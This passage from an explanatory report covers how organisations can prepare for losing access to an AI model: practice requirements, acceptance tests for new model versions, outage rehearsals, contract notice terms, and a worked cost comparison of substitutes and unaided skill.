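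American nuclear power has binding rules of this type. The eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* requires power reactor operators to actively do the job for at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take a yearly operating test. Gan and Gan suggest that firms adopt the same combination of minimum practice, regular unaided tests and a supervised return, but they would base the amount of practice on how well people detect errors, not on hours served. Nobody has yet shown that this works for staff who check AI output.

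### Testing the substitute and every new version

An organisation that has never tried its substitute can only guess at S. Bain & Company's *Resilience by Design* (2026) advises firms to check that they can leave a supplier in practice and not only on paper. It cites a survey of more than 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, in which 58% of those who had tried to migrate said the migration had failed or taken far more effort than expected. Zapier sells tools that connect different services, so it has an interest in such findings, and the survey collected impressions. Technical preparation isn't enough. In the software projects that Kim studied, 70% of those that already had a layer for switching models migrated late, compared with 72% of those without one.

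The people who would use the substitute in an outage should test it, because they will need time to learn how it behaves. They can put 50 recent cases through it and record how many acceptable results they produce in a day. They should also confirm that everyone can log in, that the firm's rules allow its data to be sent to the substitute, and that the substitute doesn't depend on the main system's provider. During the outages of 3 September 2026, a team that kept Cursor as its fallback for Claude would have found some of the same models failing in both.

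An acceptance test applies the same idea to a new version of the usual model. The analyst keeps a set of old files whose right answers she knows, runs them through both versions, and uses the results to decide whether to switch. The set has to be large enough to expose new faults. If the new version makes a new kind of mistake on one file in 50, a test with 50 files has a 64% chance of including one, and a test with 200 has a 98% chance.

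She doesn't need to read all 200 pairs of results, because new errors can appear only where the two versions give different answers. If software compares the figures and recommendations and finds differences in 30 files, she can read those in five hours at ten minutes each, instead of spending 33 hours on the full set. She will miss mistakes that both versions make, but the old version was already making those.

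The analyst should sort the new errors by whether her normal checks would catch them, rather than decide by the overall score, because a more accurate version can still let more errors through if they fall where she does not look. It also helps to set the rule in advance, for instance that she won't switch to a new version if uncaught errors rise, since she may otherwise switch because its drafts are fluent.

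Pinning a version gives her time to run the test before anything changes. If she can't pin, she can rerun 20 or 30 of the files every week and investigate when the answers shift. She should turn off the service's memory feature for these runs so the model doesn't carry over notes from earlier tests. Software teams have long tested new versions on old cases, and the studies of negative flips show that language models need such tests. No one has yet measured how much damage the tests prevent for people using a model at work.

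### Rehearsing an outage and negotiating notice

A rehearsal shows whether the separate preparations work together. The department blocks access to the model for the exercise and carries on with its list of urgent tasks. Someone records what people finished, what they put off, how many mistakes a later check found, and which instructions nobody could find. A half-day rehearsal on the substitute and another with no AI would give estimates of S and U from real work. The department should avoid days with a serious deadline, and someone needs the authority to end the exercise.

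Hospitals have had to plan for losing access to electronic patient records. They keep paper forms for orders and notes, and many keep a read-only copy of recent records on a separate machine. When the system returns, staff have to copy the paper notes into it. An office could keep templates for its briefs, a printed checklist and recent supplier files where staff can reach them without the AI service. It should also plan how staff will catch up once the service returns, which is easy to forget if rehearsals end before that stage.

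The four-day diary study by Oh and colleagues is the closest thing to a rehearsal for a language model outage. Participants misjudged how long tasks would take, which a firm would rather discover when little is at stake. The study did not test whether they coped better with a later outage.

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to test their continuity plans at least once a year. For outside technology services that support critical or important functions, they must also have tested exit plans, and their contracts must cover notice and termination. A bank that relied on a hosted model to screen payments would normally have to plan for losing it. The law covers technology suppliers in general, and its existence is not evidence that these measures reduce the harm when an AI model disappears.

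Other customers have to negotiate for notice. The most useful terms are a minimum period before a model is retired, a period when the old and new models both run, warning of changes in behaviour as well as name, and the right to export data. The analyst's case gives some idea of how long to ask for. By the earlier estimate, she needs 300 tasks to learn a new version's weak spots, which takes six weeks at ten briefs a day. With a week for the acceptance test and two for rewriting prompts, she needs nine weeks, slightly more than the 60 days Anthropic promises.

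Small customers usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, but they can compare terms before choosing a provider. They can also use a model whose weights they can download and run themselves, though they then have to buy or rent the hardware. Kim found projects that learned of a model's retirement only when requests failed, and points out that warnings may go to a contractor who set up the account years before. Any firm can prevent this by having notices sent to a shared mailbox and naming someone to read them. However, no contract would have kept Claude Fable 5 available against the government's order.

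### What practice and a substitute are worth

A hypothetical example shows how to compare these costs. A team handles 200 cases a day with its model. It could handle 120 before it adopted the model, and can now handle 90 without it. With a substitute it has tested, it handles 170. Suppose the team has a one-in-five chance each year of losing the model for 12 working days, about as long as the suspension of Fable 5 lasted.

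| What the team falls back on | Cases a day | Cases lost in 12 days | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work at today's level | 90 | 1,320 | 264 |
| Unaided work with the old skill kept | 120 | 960 | 192 |
| The tested substitute | 170 | 360 | 72 |

The substitute saves 264 − 72 = 192 cases a year on average. The team handles 200 − 170 = 30 fewer cases on each day it rehearses with the substitute, or 120 fewer a year with four rehearsals. The net gain is 72 cases a year, before counting the subscription and setup. The argument for a substitute is sound but not overwhelming, and it would be weaker if the team could clear a backlog after the model returned.

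Keeping the old skill saves 264 − 192 = 72 cases a year. Suppose, generously, that one unaided day a month is enough to keep it. Each of those days reduces output by 200 − 120 = 80 cases, or 960 a year, over 13 times the saving. The skill adds 30 cases a day when the team has neither the model nor the substitute, so practice would make up for the lost output only if the team had to work that way for 32 days a year.

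Practice can still be worthwhile if it helps people catch more errors while the model is running. If a missed error creates as much work as 20 cases, catching 48 more a year would make up for the 960 cases. That is one more error caught per thousand cases, since the team handles about 48,000 a year. This seems achievable if the staff are losing the ability to check, but no study has measured how many more errors people catch in AI output because they practise without it. A team could measure this by planting errors before it starts a practice schedule and again six months later.

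The need for practice also depends on how much work is urgent. If 20 of the 200 daily cases cannot wait, the team can finish them all unaided at its current skill level, as long as it knows which ones they are. If 110 cannot wait, it will miss 20 urgent cases a day at its current level, but would miss none with its old skill. A substitute service that handles 170 cases a day would also be enough, so practice matters most when a substitute cannot do the urgent work or when both services may fail together. The team should then practise the urgent tasks first and can leave the rest to the model.
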